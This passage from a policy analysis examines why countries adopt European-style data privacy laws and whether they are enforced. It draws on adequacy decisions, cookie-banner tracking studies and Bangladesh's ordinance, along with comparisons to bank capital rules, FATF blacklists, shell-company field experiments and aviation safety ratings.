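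The number of new data privacy laws is also becoming a poorer measure of legislative activity. Twelve countries passed their first such law in 2023 and 2024, but *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones.

### Why other counts are lower

*Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, by Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, gives the IAPP's total of 144, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates to January 2025. The IAPP counted only comprehensive national laws, so it left out the United States. Greenleaf includes the United States because its Privacy Act of 1974 covers federal agencies. In his 2015 table, 11 of 109 laws covered only companies or only public bodies.

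Greenleaf also counts separate legal jurisdictions, such as Hong Kong, Jersey and Dubai's financial centre, and laws not yet in force. The Seychelles passed a law in 2003 that had not taken effect in 2015. The UN's trade and development body, which uses slightly different definitions, counted 137 countries in 2023, when Greenleaf counted 162.

The IAPP's figure has since risen to 179. Thirty-five countries can hardly have passed privacy laws in that time, so most of the increase must come from counting more kinds of jurisdiction or law. Comparing the spread of AI laws with that of privacy laws therefore requires choosing a definition first, since two reasonable definitions can produce counts that differ by dozens of countries.

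### The adequacy arithmetic

Thirty of Greenleaf's 172 countries are in the European Economic Area (the EU's 27 members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so they apply the GDPR themselves and need no adequacy decision. Of the other 142 countries and territories, 16 have a decision, or 11%. Removing the same 30 from the IAPP's 144 would give a share of at most 14%.

The 2015 table also shows when each of the 16 first legislated.

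| First privacy law | Countries and territories outside the EEA | With an adequacy decision |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 1995 | 16 | 10 |
| After 1995 | About 126 | 6 |
| Total | 142 | 16 |

Ten of the 16 therefore had a law by 1995, when the EU adopted the directive that created adequacy decisions. The other six, Argentina, Andorra, Uruguay, Japan, the Faroe Islands and Brazil, passed their first laws later. The pressure may have changed the content of the earlier laws, as it did in South Korea, but it cannot explain why most of the 16 had a law.

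The small share shows that few governments were rewarded for legislating, but more may have hoped to be. Brazil waited more than seven years for its adequacy decision, and Kenya is still waiting. Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club* that the Commission chooses which countries to negotiate with and that its criteria include the overall political relationship. A government could therefore do everything the EU's text asks and still be left out.

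But governments could also see these odds. By the end of 2020 the EU had granted only 14 adequacy decisions, so a government that legislated in 2021 mainly to win one was unlikely to succeed. Cuba and Laos, which were among the countries that passed laws in 2021 and 2022, had little chance of satisfying the EU on independent supervision.

Subtracting the EEA leaves out another form of leverage, because countries that want to join the EU must adopt its law. Thirteen countries have joined since 2004, and by Greenleaf's dates nine of them passed their first privacy law between 1996 and 2003. Nine more countries are now official candidates, and all of them passed privacy laws after 1995.

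Adding the six later adequacy recipients to the nine new members gives 15 countries, about 11% of the 138 that have legislated since 1995. Including the candidates raises the share to 17%. Some of these countries would have legislated anyway, while others outside the group legislated in the hope of an adequacy decision they did not receive, so the share explained by leverage could be lower or higher. Still, leverage could account for a majority of the laws only if it had worked mostly on countries that hoped for a decision and did not receive one.

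### Estimating what raises the chance of a law

Researchers can test such explanations with event history analysis, a statistical method that estimates what makes an event more likely to happen in a given year. The data have one row for each country in each year until it adopts the law, after which the country drops out. Countries that never adopt it stay in the data to the end, so their resistance counts as evidence too. If h is the chance that a country without the law adopts it that year, a common version of the model is

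log(h / (1 − h)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a possible cause, such as the share of the country's exports that go to the EU, the number of neighbours with a law, or a recent court ruling on privacy. Each b measures how strongly that cause is associated with adoption when the others stay the same.

Suppose a country normally has a 5% chance of passing an AI safety law each year, and that being in trade talks with the EU doubles the odds. The yearly chance then rises to about 9.5%, and the chance of passing a law over ten years rises from 40% to 63%.

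Sociologists have used the method on many kinds of law. Andrew Davis examined the spread of laws against marital rape across 131 countries between 1979 and 2013. Nobody appears to have published such a study of why countries adopt data privacy laws, although much of the data exists. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) extends Greenleaf's list into a panel of 158 countries, but uses it to study how the laws affected investment in data centres.

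A study of adoption still could not easily separate pressure from copying, because the Caribbean states that signed a trade treaty with the EU in 2008 are also neighbours that share legal drafters. It would also count a strong law and an empty one as the same event unless the researchers coded the laws' content.

### A rule that spread through pressure

The spread of regulatory data protection, which is unrelated to privacy law despite the similar name, is an example of a clear result. Regulatory data protection gives drug companies exclusive rights over the clinical trial data they submit to regulators, which delays competition from cheaper generic medicines and raises prices. Before 1990, only 14 highly developed countries had it. Sixty more have adopted it since, including many with no drug industry of their own to protect.

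Michael (2016), in *International Coercion and the Diffusion of Regulatory Data Protection*, used event history analysis to study why countries adopted the rule. They were much more likely to adopt it if they signed a trade agreement with the United States or applied to join the EU, even after he allowed for other political and economic differences. EU applicants adopted it on average four years before joining. He found no support for explanations based on learning, mimicry or international organisations.

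Michael then checked the statistics against documents. Leaked American diplomatic cables showed governments opposing the rule in trade talks and eventually giving way, and EU accession papers showed applicants trying to delay it as long as possible. Without this evidence, the correlation could mean that governments already friendly to drug companies were more likely to seek trade agreements.

Privacy laws spread at least as fast. Between 1990 and January 2015, 88 countries passed their first one, so speed alone is weak evidence of what caused the spread. But the politics were different. Exclusive rights over trial data mostly benefit foreign companies and cost local patients money, so few people in the adopting country would campaign for them. Privacy laws give rights to the country's own residents, and some residents of India and Kenya went to court for them. The United States also made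 its demand a condition of signing the trade agreement, whereas most countries can do without an EU adequacy decision and use contracts instead.

### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Timing | Text | Trade ties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leverage | After the EU tightens its rules or opens talks | Closest to EU law where the EU checks | Countries that sell most to the EU go first | Enough to keep access |
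| Emulation | Soon after similar or respected countries, before results are in | Close to a model or a neighbour's law, including its oddities | Little connection | Weak if the aim is status |
| Learning | After the results of earlier laws are known | Selective, with failed provisions changed | Little connection | As good as officials can afford |
| Local demand | After a scandal, a court ruling or a disputed state project | Varies with what people at home wanted | Little connection | Strongest where people use the law in court |

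The timing gives leverage only modest support. Greenleaf's 2015 table lists 56 laws outside Europe. Eight date from 1995 or earlier, and only two more followed by the end of 1999. The rest came steadily, with 21 in the 2000s and 25 between 2010 and January 2015. The GDPR did not cause an obvious surge in first laws either. Worldwide there were 29 in the five years before January 2015 and about 33 in the next five, which include the GDPR's adoption and its first fines. Legislating takes years, so the later laws could be a delayed response to the 1995 directive, but a general rise in the use of computers would produce a similar pattern.

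European influence explains revisions better. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey list notable changes in the second half of 2024 in Botswana, Chile, Malaysia, Monaco, Turkey, Peru and Vietnam, many of which brought the law closer to the GDPR. Malaysia, for instance, gave companies 72 hours to report a data breach, the same deadline as in the EU, and Peru gave them 48. None of the seven has an EU adequacy decision, and a government doing only the minimum to satisfy the EU would have had no reason to set a shorter deadline than the EU's.

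The wording of the laws mostly favours emulation. Countries' laws resemble those of their neighbours, and in southern Africa they share the quirks of a common draft. The EU looks closely at rules on sending data abroad, but the strictness of those rules does not match which countries have won its approval. Kässi and Lehdonvirta graded the rules from 0 to 6 with the help of a language model, whose grades matched a human reviewer's on all 20 laws checked. The EU scored 4. Canada (1) and Japan (3) have EU adequacy decisions, while Russia and Saudi Arabia (both 5) and China and Egypt (both 6) do not. Governments in the stricter group may be copying a European type of rule to keep data under their own control, which has little to do with access to Europe.

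The effect of trade ties is harder to assess without a proper statistical study. The United States has no general federal privacy law despite its enormous digital trade with the EU, while Cuba has a law and little such trade. These cases count against leverage, though the broader pattern fits it better. In 2023 only 48% of the least developed countries had a law, against 71% of all countries, and the poorest countries sell few data services to Europe. But they also have fewer officials to draft laws and fewer people whose lives depend on databases, which could also explain the gap. Michael Pisa, writing for the OECD, attributes the recent acceleration in adoption in low- and middle-income countries to growing concern about the misuse of data, which points to local demand.

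Nor did companies have much reason to lobby for European rules at home, as Bradford expected, since many reserved the stronger rights for Europeans.

The enforcement record fits worst with the idea that governments were trying to satisfy the EU. The Commission looks for an independent authority, but in January 2015, 14 of the 56 countries and territories outside Europe with a privacy law had no specialised authority, either because the law did not create one or because the government had not set it up. South Africa and the Philippines had provided for an authority but not established it. Chile had gone without one since 1999, and its government was only then proposing to add one.

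## Data protection laws in practice

A privacy law probably changes little without a regulator, though companies sometimes obey rules that nobody enforces. Even a well-staffed regulator doesn't guarantee compliance. Researchers therefore have to look at how organisations treat people's data to learn whether European-style laws changed anything.

### Form and routine

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how an organisation can satisfy outsiders without changing its work. Customers, funders and governments expect an organisation to have certain departments, job titles and procedures, and they trust it less if it lacks them. If the procedures are expensive or get in the way, the organisation can adopt them formally while its staff carry on as before. Sociologists call this decoupling, and it often results in paper compliance.

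A hospital might appoint a data protection officer, publish a privacy policy and train new staff in it, while the nurses on a busy ward still share one password because logging in separately takes too long. The hospital has everything an outsider would ask to see, yet anyone on the ward can open any patient's record. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations sustain this gap between policy and practice, known as decoupling, by avoiding close inspection and relying on good faith. Decoupling should therefore be common where outsiders judge by documents, and rarer where they examine the work itself, as aviation inspectors do.

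Sociologists later applied the idea to governments, which may pass a law because other states expect a modern country to have one. With privacy laws, a gap between rules and practice can arise twice, when a government enacts a law it does not enforce and when a company writes a policy it does not follow.

Few tests outside Europe have examined organisations' internal practices, apart from the access requests that Canadians sent to airlines and social media companies. Web tracking is easier to study because a browser can record every outside company that a page contacts.

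### The same websites from ten countries

In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) compared website tracking in ten countries in January 2025. They rented a server in each country and had it visit 525 of the world's most popular sites, all with .com addresses. In every country except the United States, it also visited 525 popular sites with the country's own ending, such as .de for Germany. The automated browser stayed on each site for a minute and clicked nothing. Software checked the outside domains each site contacted against a list of known advertising, analytics and social media trackers, and counted repeated contacts with one domain for the same purpose once.

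Seven of the countries have opt-in laws, which require a site to get a visitor's consent before tracking them. The other three, Australia, Canada and the United States (where the researchers used California's law), let sites track people until they object. A browser that clicks nothing gives no consent, so it should encounter few trackers in the opt-in countries. The table gives the results for the 420 global sites that loaded in all ten countries.

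| Visitor's location | Consent rule | Average tracker connections per site | Sites showing a consent banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Opt-in | 4.2 | 74% |
| Spain | Opt-in | 5.3 | 73% |
| Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Canada | Opt-in, except Canada | About 9.1 | 37% to 46% |
| Australia | Opt-out | 11.2 | 37% to 46% |
| California | Opt-out | 11.7 | 37% to 46% |

Visitors from the two EU countries met 50.5% fewer trackers than visitors from the other eight, who averaged 9.7. The middle group's figure of 9.1 is calculated from that average. By law, Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea require prior consent much as Germany does, but visitors from those countries had an experience closer to that of Australians and Californians.

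The main duties in India's data protection act will not apply until May 2027, so Indian sites had no new consent rule to follow in January 2025. India's result therefore does not show that companies broke the law. The other four countries already had laws in force.

Local sites differed even more. German sites averaged 0.9 tracker connections and Australian sites 14.1, and 44.6% of German sites contacted at least one tracker, compared with 96% of Australian sites. In South Korea, 75.9% of local sites contacted a tracker, but only 1.8% displayed a banner. Yet Korean sites averaged about as few connections as Spanish ones. Korean companies seem to track people less than the missing banners would suggest, though many do so without asking for consent.

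Of the 420 global sites, 119 (28%) showed a banner in all ten countries, 97 showed none anywhere, and 107 showed one in Germany and Spain and in at most one other country. The last group used geofencing, which means treating users differently according to the country they connect from. Yu and colleagues see a moderate Brussels Effect in the 28%, but conclude that EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield" that protects people in Europe and does little for anyone else.

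Even the 28% may overstate what Europe exported. The researchers counted any visible notice about data as a banner, so a site counted even if its trackers were already running when a visitor in Sydney saw the notice. The lack of a banner also doesn't mean that a site has nothing to ask consent for. Global sites without a banner made 9.6 connections on average, compared with 7.6 for those with one.

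### How far the comparison goes

The gap between Europe and elsewhere is probably real, because other researchers found it with different tools. *RegTrack* (Prasad, Vora and colleagues, 2026) measured tracking on 743 popular sites visited from eight places, including Ohio, Mumbai, Singapore, Frankfurt, Paris and Dublin. Before anyone clicked on a banner, visitors in the three EU cities encountered about 80% fewer advertising and tracking domains. When the browser accepted everything, the average on sites with a banner rose from 9.3 domains to 33.9 in France, but only from 48.5 to 56.2 in Ohio, where most trackers had loaded before consent.

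Prasad and colleagues cite a user study in which 72% of participants chose "accept all" or an equivalent. If that share held in both places and everyone else ignored the banner, a visitor in France would encounter an average of 27 tracking domains on a site with a banner, compared with 54 for a visitor in Ohio. By this rough estimate, European law halves the tracking people experience.

It is less clear that enforcement explains the difference. Yu and colleagues graded enforcement themselves, rating Germany and Spain high, Australia, Canada, California and South Korea medium, and the rest low. They based the high grade partly on 833 fines worth €3.0 billion, but that total is for the whole EU. Outside Europe, the grades do not predict tracking, since Australia and California have more active regulators than Brazil and also more trackers. Australian and Californian law allows tracking until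 the user objects. The study covers only two EU countries, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their correlational results cannot show whether a country's law caused the behaviour they saw.

Help Net Security's trade-press summary of the research, *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*, went further and concluded that a privacy law without active regulators leads to nearly as much tracking as no law. The research cannot show that, because all ten countries have a privacy law. A fairer test of enforcement would compare places with the same law but different regulators, as in Europe.

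### Paper compliance in Europe

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent for cookies that a site doesn't strictly need, and the GDPR requires that consent to be informed, freely given and as easy to refuse as to give. Website owners responded quickly to the GDPR. The share of European sites with a consent notice rose from 46.1% in January 2018 to 62.1% by the end of May, according to *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2018).

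A cookie banner suits an organisation that wants to look compliant, since it is easy to add and every visitor sees it. Many banners have offered visitors little choice. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on internet privacy rules, reports estimates that between 54% and 95% of cookie banners fall short of the GDPR's standard for consent. Seven years after the regulation took effect, *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) still found that 44% of European sites with a consent dialog set cookies before the visitor had answered, compared with 83% of American ones.

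Midas Nouwens and colleagues looked for consent banners from five large suppliers on the 10,000 most popular British sites, and found that only 11.8% of those banners met minimal legal requirements. In an experiment, removing the reject button from the first screen raised the share of people who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points. A site can therefore keep most of its tracking by moving the reject button one click away, while its records still show that visitors agreed.

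The evidence is thinner for other parts of the GDPR. Li, Li and colleagues (2023, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*) reviewed research on EU data protection law published between 1995 and March 2022 and found little or no work that tested the regulation against its own aims. Researchers had mostly studied what was easy to collect, such as privacy policies, banners and survey answers. They had tested the right of access more often than all the other individual rights combined, and had paid little attention to security or impact assessments.

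Where researchers could check, companies had usually improved their documents more than their conduct. Cloud companies rewrote their contracts, and privacy policies covered more of the required topics. But in a sample of 160 policies from makers of internet-connected devices, half did not mention the right to move one's data elsewhere, and none explained how to transfer it directly. A study of Android apps found that only about 4% had a sufficient legal basis for the tracking they did. When customers asked, three of seven Swedish insurers gave them no information about the basic workings behind their premiums.

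Li and colleagues object to judging the GDPR as a whole a success or a failure. In their view, it works less by command than by building an infrastructure of officers, procedures and rights that people and regulators can later use. This defence is reasonable, and Kenyan campaigners did use an imported requirement in this way. But it depends on someone pressing organisations to act, because unused infrastructure is hard to distinguish from decoupling.

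### One law, many regulators

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to recreate old versions of 11,364 websites from all 30 countries that apply the GDPR, covering September 2018 to September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that showed a banner throughout, the share that let visitors refuse as well as accept rose from 2.9% to 30.7%. Some conduct changed, but slowly, and after six years most of these banners still did not offer both options.

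The law was the same everywhere, yet by 2024 the share ranged from 14% in Bulgaria and Lithuania to 61% in Denmark. Dimova and colleagues compared these shares with the number of cookie cases in each country and with whether the regulator had published guidance on banners. The correlation was 0.42 for cases and 0.62 for guidance, where 1 is a perfect match. Squaring these figures shows that about 18% of the variation between countries was associated with cases and about 38% with guidance.

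In France, however, guidance did little by itself. CNIL, the data protection authority, published recommendations in January 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to comply, but neither date brought a marked rise in sites with a reject option. On 31 December 2021, it penalised Google and Meta for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. By March 2022 the researchers counted 16% more French sites with a reject option, and a further 22% by September. Google changed its banner across the EU, so the French regulator's action also affected what people saw in other countries.

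Private complaints worked in a similar way. In May 2021 the campaign group noyb challenged 500 sites that used banners from OneTrust, a large supplier of consent software. By August, 42% had fixed the problem. Dimova and colleagues found similar improvements on sites that built their own banners, and concluded that website owners responded to the pressure while the suppliers did little.

These results need some caution because the archives missed about half of the banners, and one of the researchers works for CNIL and the results reflect well on its decision. Still, the broad finding fits Meyer and Rowan's expectation. Many owners kept a banner that offered no real choice until a regulator or campaigner looked at the banner itself and threatened to act.

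### Laws without a working regulator

Most countries that adopt European privacy law have fewer means to apply it than EU members do. Pisa, Nwankwo and Dixon, writing for the OECD in 2021, reported that most countries that had adopted parts of the GDPR were struggling with its breadth and complexity, though they described the evidence as early and partly anecdotal. Regulators in poorer countries often depended on the ministries they were meant to supervise. Even EU members, with about 25 years of practice under the earlier directive, had difficulty with the new law. In Poland, 23% of the municipal offices in one survey said they could not comply, and blamed shortages of training, money and support from management.

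Some governments pass a data protection law but delay bringing it into force, as South Africa did with most of its act for seven years and Seychelles with its whole act for at least twelve. Even after a law takes effect, sanctions can be rare or focus on issues other than consent. Yu and colleagues found no major enforcement actions on consent in Singapore or South Africa, though both countries' laws are more than a decade old. Brazil's data protection authority has begun to punish violations, mostly data breaches, and its first cases largely concerned public bodies.

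### Bangladesh

In July 2023 a flaw in Bangladesh's register of births and deaths exposed the personal details of more than 50 million people. Journalists also found government employees selling identity records and phone data through social media groups. In 2025 the government issued three ordinances, on personal data protection, cyber security and data governance. *When Data Protection Fails to Protect* (Saha, Chan and Sultana, 2026) examines them together to see what enforcement would require.

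Researchers found that the government had kept control of the new regulator. It belongs to the office of the prime minister, who also chairs the board that sets its policy. The board has one civil society member, whom ministers can remove early. The government can give the regulator binding orders on grounds such as national security and public order. The ordinance also exempts much of the state's work, including policing and taxation, from its main rules on consent and lawful processing.

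The ordinance sets technical requirements far beyond what Bangladesh can supervise. When someone corrects a record, the change must reach every registry and backup and leave a trail that nobody can alter, for instance on a blockchain. Yet many courtrooms cannot play a video recording. The ordinance also needs auditors and officials who understand both law and computer systems, but most civil servants are generalists, and universities seldom teach the two subjects together.

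Saha and colleagues point out that the ordinance treats each person as the sole user of their own phone and accounts, a problem that more money would not solve. Families share phones, and many people ask a relative, shopkeeper or cybercafé operator to fill in forms and look after passwords. The researchers call these helpers "human bridges". The ordinance lets someone act for a child or a legally incapable adult, but it does not cover a helper who uploads a customer's identity card. People may therefore lose control of their data before the formal protections begin.

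The researchers analysed legal texts collected between November 2025 and January 2026, too soon to observe much enforcement. Later events support some of their concerns. IANS's *Bangladesh's data protection law lacks power to protect citizen data* (2026), citing the Daily Star, says the enacted law does not require organisations to report data breaches, even after a ransom attack on a supermarket chain compromised the data of four million customers. Sellers on Facebook were offering the national voter register, with home addresses, for 30 to 250 taka, at most about two dollars.

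Under the 2025 ordinance, organisations were expected to keep records of breach notifications, but that duty may have been dropped before enactment. In November 2026, Access Now's *Supporting a progressive digital reform agenda for Bangladesh*, a joint letter from civil society groups, urged the government to restore safeguards "that have been stripped away".

### Outside pressure or lack of means

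Laws like these may be poorly enforced because governments passed them to satisfy outsiders and then stopped there. Another possible reason is that enforcement takes inspectors, engineers and judges, whom poor countries lack regardless of where their laws came from.

The European figures allow a rough test of McNicholas and Crum's prediction that laws adopted under economic pressure work worse. Countries that joined the EU from 2004 onwards had to adopt its data protection law as a condition of entry, while older members had helped to write the 1995 directive or adopted it when they already belonged to the union. The table groups the 23 members for which Dimova and colleagues give figures.

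| | Joined before 2004 | Joined since 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 13 | 10 |
| Average share of banners with a reject option, September 2024 | 38% | 25% |
| Lowest and highest share | Greece 21%, Denmark 61% | Bulgaria 14%, Slovakia 43% |
| Cookie cases recorded | 268 | 19 |
| Regulators with published guidance on banners | 11 | 1 or 2 |

The newer members' regulators brought far fewer cases, which is consistent with the idea that pressure produces poorly enforced laws. But these countries are also poorer on average, which would predict the same gap. The case count comes from an open wiki that may miss decisions in some countries, but missing decisions are unlikely to explain a gap of 268 to 19.

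In Slovakia, 43% of cookie banners had a reject option, and in Czechia 40% did, higher shares than in Belgium, the Netherlands or Sweden. Sweden wrote the world's first national data protection law and is among the richest countries in the group, yet its share was only 27%. Neither a law's local origin nor national wealth was enough to ensure compliance. Slovakia had no recorded cases or guidance of its own, and Dimova and colleagues suggest that its sites responded to enforcement elsewhere.

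Outside the EU, foreign pressure and poverty don't easily explain every case of weak data protection. India's law followed a ruling by its own Supreme Court, but the government still postponed companies' duties for years. Singapore can afford a strong regulator but has done little to enforce consent.

Lack of money and staff better explains the weakness of Kenya's data protection office and much of what Saha and colleagues describe. But it does not explain why Bangladesh placed its regulator under the prime minister or exempted so much of the state. An independent board would have cost little more than a dependent one. A government that holds large databases on its citizens has its own reasons to prefer a weak regulator, whether or not foreigners asked for the law.

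Outside pressure can strengthen enforcement. While seeking an EU adequacy decision, South Korea made its data protection commission independent and gave it powers to punish violations, and the commission later fined Meta about $15 million. Yet fewer than one in fifty popular South Korean sites shows a consent banner. European negotiators could insist on an independent regulator, but Korean officials still decided which rules to enforce.

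## Compliance with banking, money-laundering and aviation rules

Rich countries have also used access to their markets to spread rules on banking, money laundering and aviation safety. In these fields, researchers and inspectors have compared what governments promised with what banks, company agents and regulators did.

### Bank capital in East Asia

A bank's capital is what its owners would have left if it sold everything and repaid everyone it owed. A bank with enough capital can survive many bad loans. In 1988 central bankers from rich countries agreed the Basle Accord, which set a bank's minimum capital at 8% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

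Banks failed across East Asia in the financial crisis of 1997–98, and most governments in the region then promised to adopt international standards. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made reform a condition of its rescue loans, and officials expected investors to avoid countries that lagged. In *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?*, Walter (2004), a political economist, checked whether the banks had become as strong as their accounts suggested. The table compares official capital ratios from early 2002 with the financial strength ratings Moody's gave a year later, on a scale from A (strongest) to E.

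| Country | Average official capital ratio | Moody's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D− |
| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| United States | 12.4% | B |
| South Korea | 10.8% | D− |

On the official figures, Indonesian and Thai banks were better protected than American ones. Moody's thought they were among the weakest it rated.

Thailand shows how this could happen. When a Thai bank rescheduled a bad loan, it could move the loan to a milder category and count it as healthy after three months of repayments, while American rules required six months. From April 2000 it could count some rescheduled loans as healthy immediately. Banks also had to set aside less money for a bad loan if the borrower had pledged property, and they could value that property as if the market were normal.

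Suppose a bank has lent 100 billion baht, has 12 billion of capital before accounting for bad loans, and must write off three-quarters of any loan it classifies as bad. Under lenient rules it classifies 4 billion as bad and writes off 3 billion, leaving 9 billion of capital against 97 billion of loans, a comfortable 9.3%. Under strict rules it classifies 20 billion as bad and writes off 15 billion, so it owes 3 billion more than it owns.

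Something similar happened at Thai Danu Bank, which belonged to the Singaporean group DBS and was solvent by Thai standards but not by Singapore's. Singapore's regulator made DBS disclose that the Thai bank's bad loans would be about five times higher under Singapore's rules.

In *Governing finance*, his later book on Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, Walter calls this "mock" compliance. A government formally adopts an international standard, but the government itself, its officials or its companies quietly depart from it. This form of paper compliance is meant to satisfy outsiders, and Walter expects it where a rule is expensive to follow and compliance is hard for outsiders to check. Eight of ten large East Asian economies met the IMF's standard for publishing economic statistics, which costs companies little and can be checked online by anyone. None had fully adopted international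 accounting standards, which are expensive for companies and hard to verify.

Strict capital rules would have forced Thailand to close or rescue many banks in the middle of a slump. The IMF and World Bank also had reason to keep quiet, because a public statement that Thai banks were short of capital could have started a run on them. By February 2004 Thailand had not published any of the assessments the two institutions offered. Singapore's banks had suffered less in the crisis, so the government could more easily set its minimum capital requirement at 12%.

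Walter's explanation relies on a few countries, and ratings are opinions, but others have described the same behaviour. *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia* (Carney, 2011) found that people in the region "generally feign compliance" with international corporate governance rules.

### Blacklists for money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which a group of mostly rich countries founded in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds. Its assessors review each country about once a decade. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "blacklist", and those that have promised to fix them on a "grey list".

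FATF listing is supposed to work through banks. A bank in a small country usually needs a larger bank abroad to handle its payments in dollars. When the FATF lists the small country, the larger bank has to examine those payments more closely, so it may delay them, charge more or close the account. Importers then wait longer to pay suppliers, and local banks lose business. The political scientist Julia Morse describes the effect on lending in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). In *The Bankers' Blacklist*, she argues that the listed country's own banks then press their government for stricter laws, which leads to real improvements in compliance.

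*FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) questions whether markets punish listed countries at all. Morse had estimated that listing reduced cross-border bank lending by about 14%, but gaps in the economic data limited this estimate to ten of the 47 listed countries. When Case-Ruchala and Nance included the rest, the fall was under 3% and could have been chance. They also found no loss of foreign investment or development aid. Banks already screen customers against dozens of lists and buy risk profiles of individual clients, so they may learn little from another list.

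Governments can still legislate because they expect to be punished if they don't. An official told J. C. Sharman, a political scientist who studies tax havens, that the prospect of blacklisting had concentrated policymakers' minds like "a gun to the head". This leverage depends on governments believing they will be punished, but it differs from legitimacy because an official can fear a penalty without respecting the rule.

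In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations against money laundering, up from 36% in 2012. Since 2013 its assessors have also graded whether those laws work, and countries do much worse on that measure. Only about one in ten was effective at keeping criminals from hiding behind companies. Marcus Pleyer, then the FATF's president, complained in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers "take a basic tick-box approach".

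### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has a legal identity but no real business. It can own property and hold a bank account, so if nobody recorded who controls it, the police may trace stolen money to the company and get no further. FATF standards require countries to make sure the authorities can find the owner. In practice, this depends on whether the agents who set up companies ask customers for identification.

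To find out whether agents do so, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 fictional consultants for *Global Shell Games*. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which documents the agent needed. They used several versions of the email and assigned them at random. In the basic version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption. In others, the consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement, or came from a country that officials associated with terrorist financing and worked for Muslim charities. Some emails cited the FATF rule or its penalties, and some offered to pay extra to avoid the paperwork.

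Agents complied fully if they asked for a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID. Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. The researchers calculated how many agents a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered an untraceable company.

| Agent's location | Approaches needed | Share of approaches that led to such an offer |
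|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 | 4% |
| Developing countries | 12 | 8% |
| United States (separate sample) | 10.9 | 9% |
| Rich countries | 7.8 | 13% |

Tax havens, which rich governments had long accused of secrecy, therefore followed the rule much better than the countries that wrote it. The American figure would be worse if more agents there had answered. About 77% of American agents did not reply, but 41.5% of those who did asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Using data on 1,639 firms in 176 countries, Allred, Findley and colleagues also found in *Anonymous shell companies* that firms in rich countries complied significantly less.

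Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that citing international law did not significantly improve compliance. In the international sample, an offer of extra money reduced the share of agents who asked for certified documents from 18.9% to 14.2%. The result on international law is weak evidence against the view that rules spread through legitimacy, because a stranger asking for secrecy is an odd person to hear the rule from. The experiment also measured only what agents requested by email, and an agent who asks for a passport may not check it.

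Pressure probably explains much of the tax havens' record. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the experiment with a database of financial laws in 61 countries and territories. In 2000 most havens had weaker laws than the large economies, but by 2015, after years of pressure, many had stricter ones. Among the 22 places with enough replies, stricter laws were associated with better conduct, though they accounted for only about 17% of the variation in conduct. American agents behaved far worse than American law would predict, and British agents somewhat worse than British law would predict.

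A second round in 2020–21 found no improvement. The share of approaches that led to an offer without any identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that got a fully compliant response fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of agents, so the change may not be real, but ten years of new legislation had not visibly made anonymous companies harder to buy. One popular reform, the public register of owners, did not at first require proof, and Britain's register included an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

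The FATF had little influence over the United States. In 2016 its assessors gave American rules on company ownership the lowest grade, but it never put the country on its grey or black list. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from that requirement.

### Aviation safety ratings

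In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began rating foreign aviation regulators against the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. These standards make an airline's home country responsible for checking its pilots, aircraft and maintenance.

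The FAA rates a country's aviation regulator, not its individual airlines. Its team reads the country's aviation law and also examines how many inspectors the regulator employs, how it trained them, how it issued licences and whether it followed up on the faults it found. A country that meets the standards is in Category 1. If it falls to Category 2, its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and American airlines can no longer sell seats on those flights under their own codes.

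Governments have responded by changing how they regulate. In January 2014 India's cabinet approved 75 more full-time inspectors, eleven days before the FAA downgraded the country. India regained Category 1 in April 2015. While Mexico was in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023, US airlines could add flights between the two countries but Mexican airlines could not. A downgrade therefore gives a country's airlines a strong reason to demand a better regulator, even though the regulator will then inspect them more closely.

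Thailand, which had disguised the condition of its banks, did much more to comply with aviation rules. In 2015 ICAO publicly flagged serious concerns about how Thailand certified its airlines, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The government replaced its aviation department with a new authority, which re-examined the airlines that flew abroad and grounded several international services until the operators passed. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. The FAA downgraded Thailand in December 2015, when no Thai airline was flying to the United States, and did not restore the rating until April 2025. Pressure from closer markets therefore probably mattered more at first.

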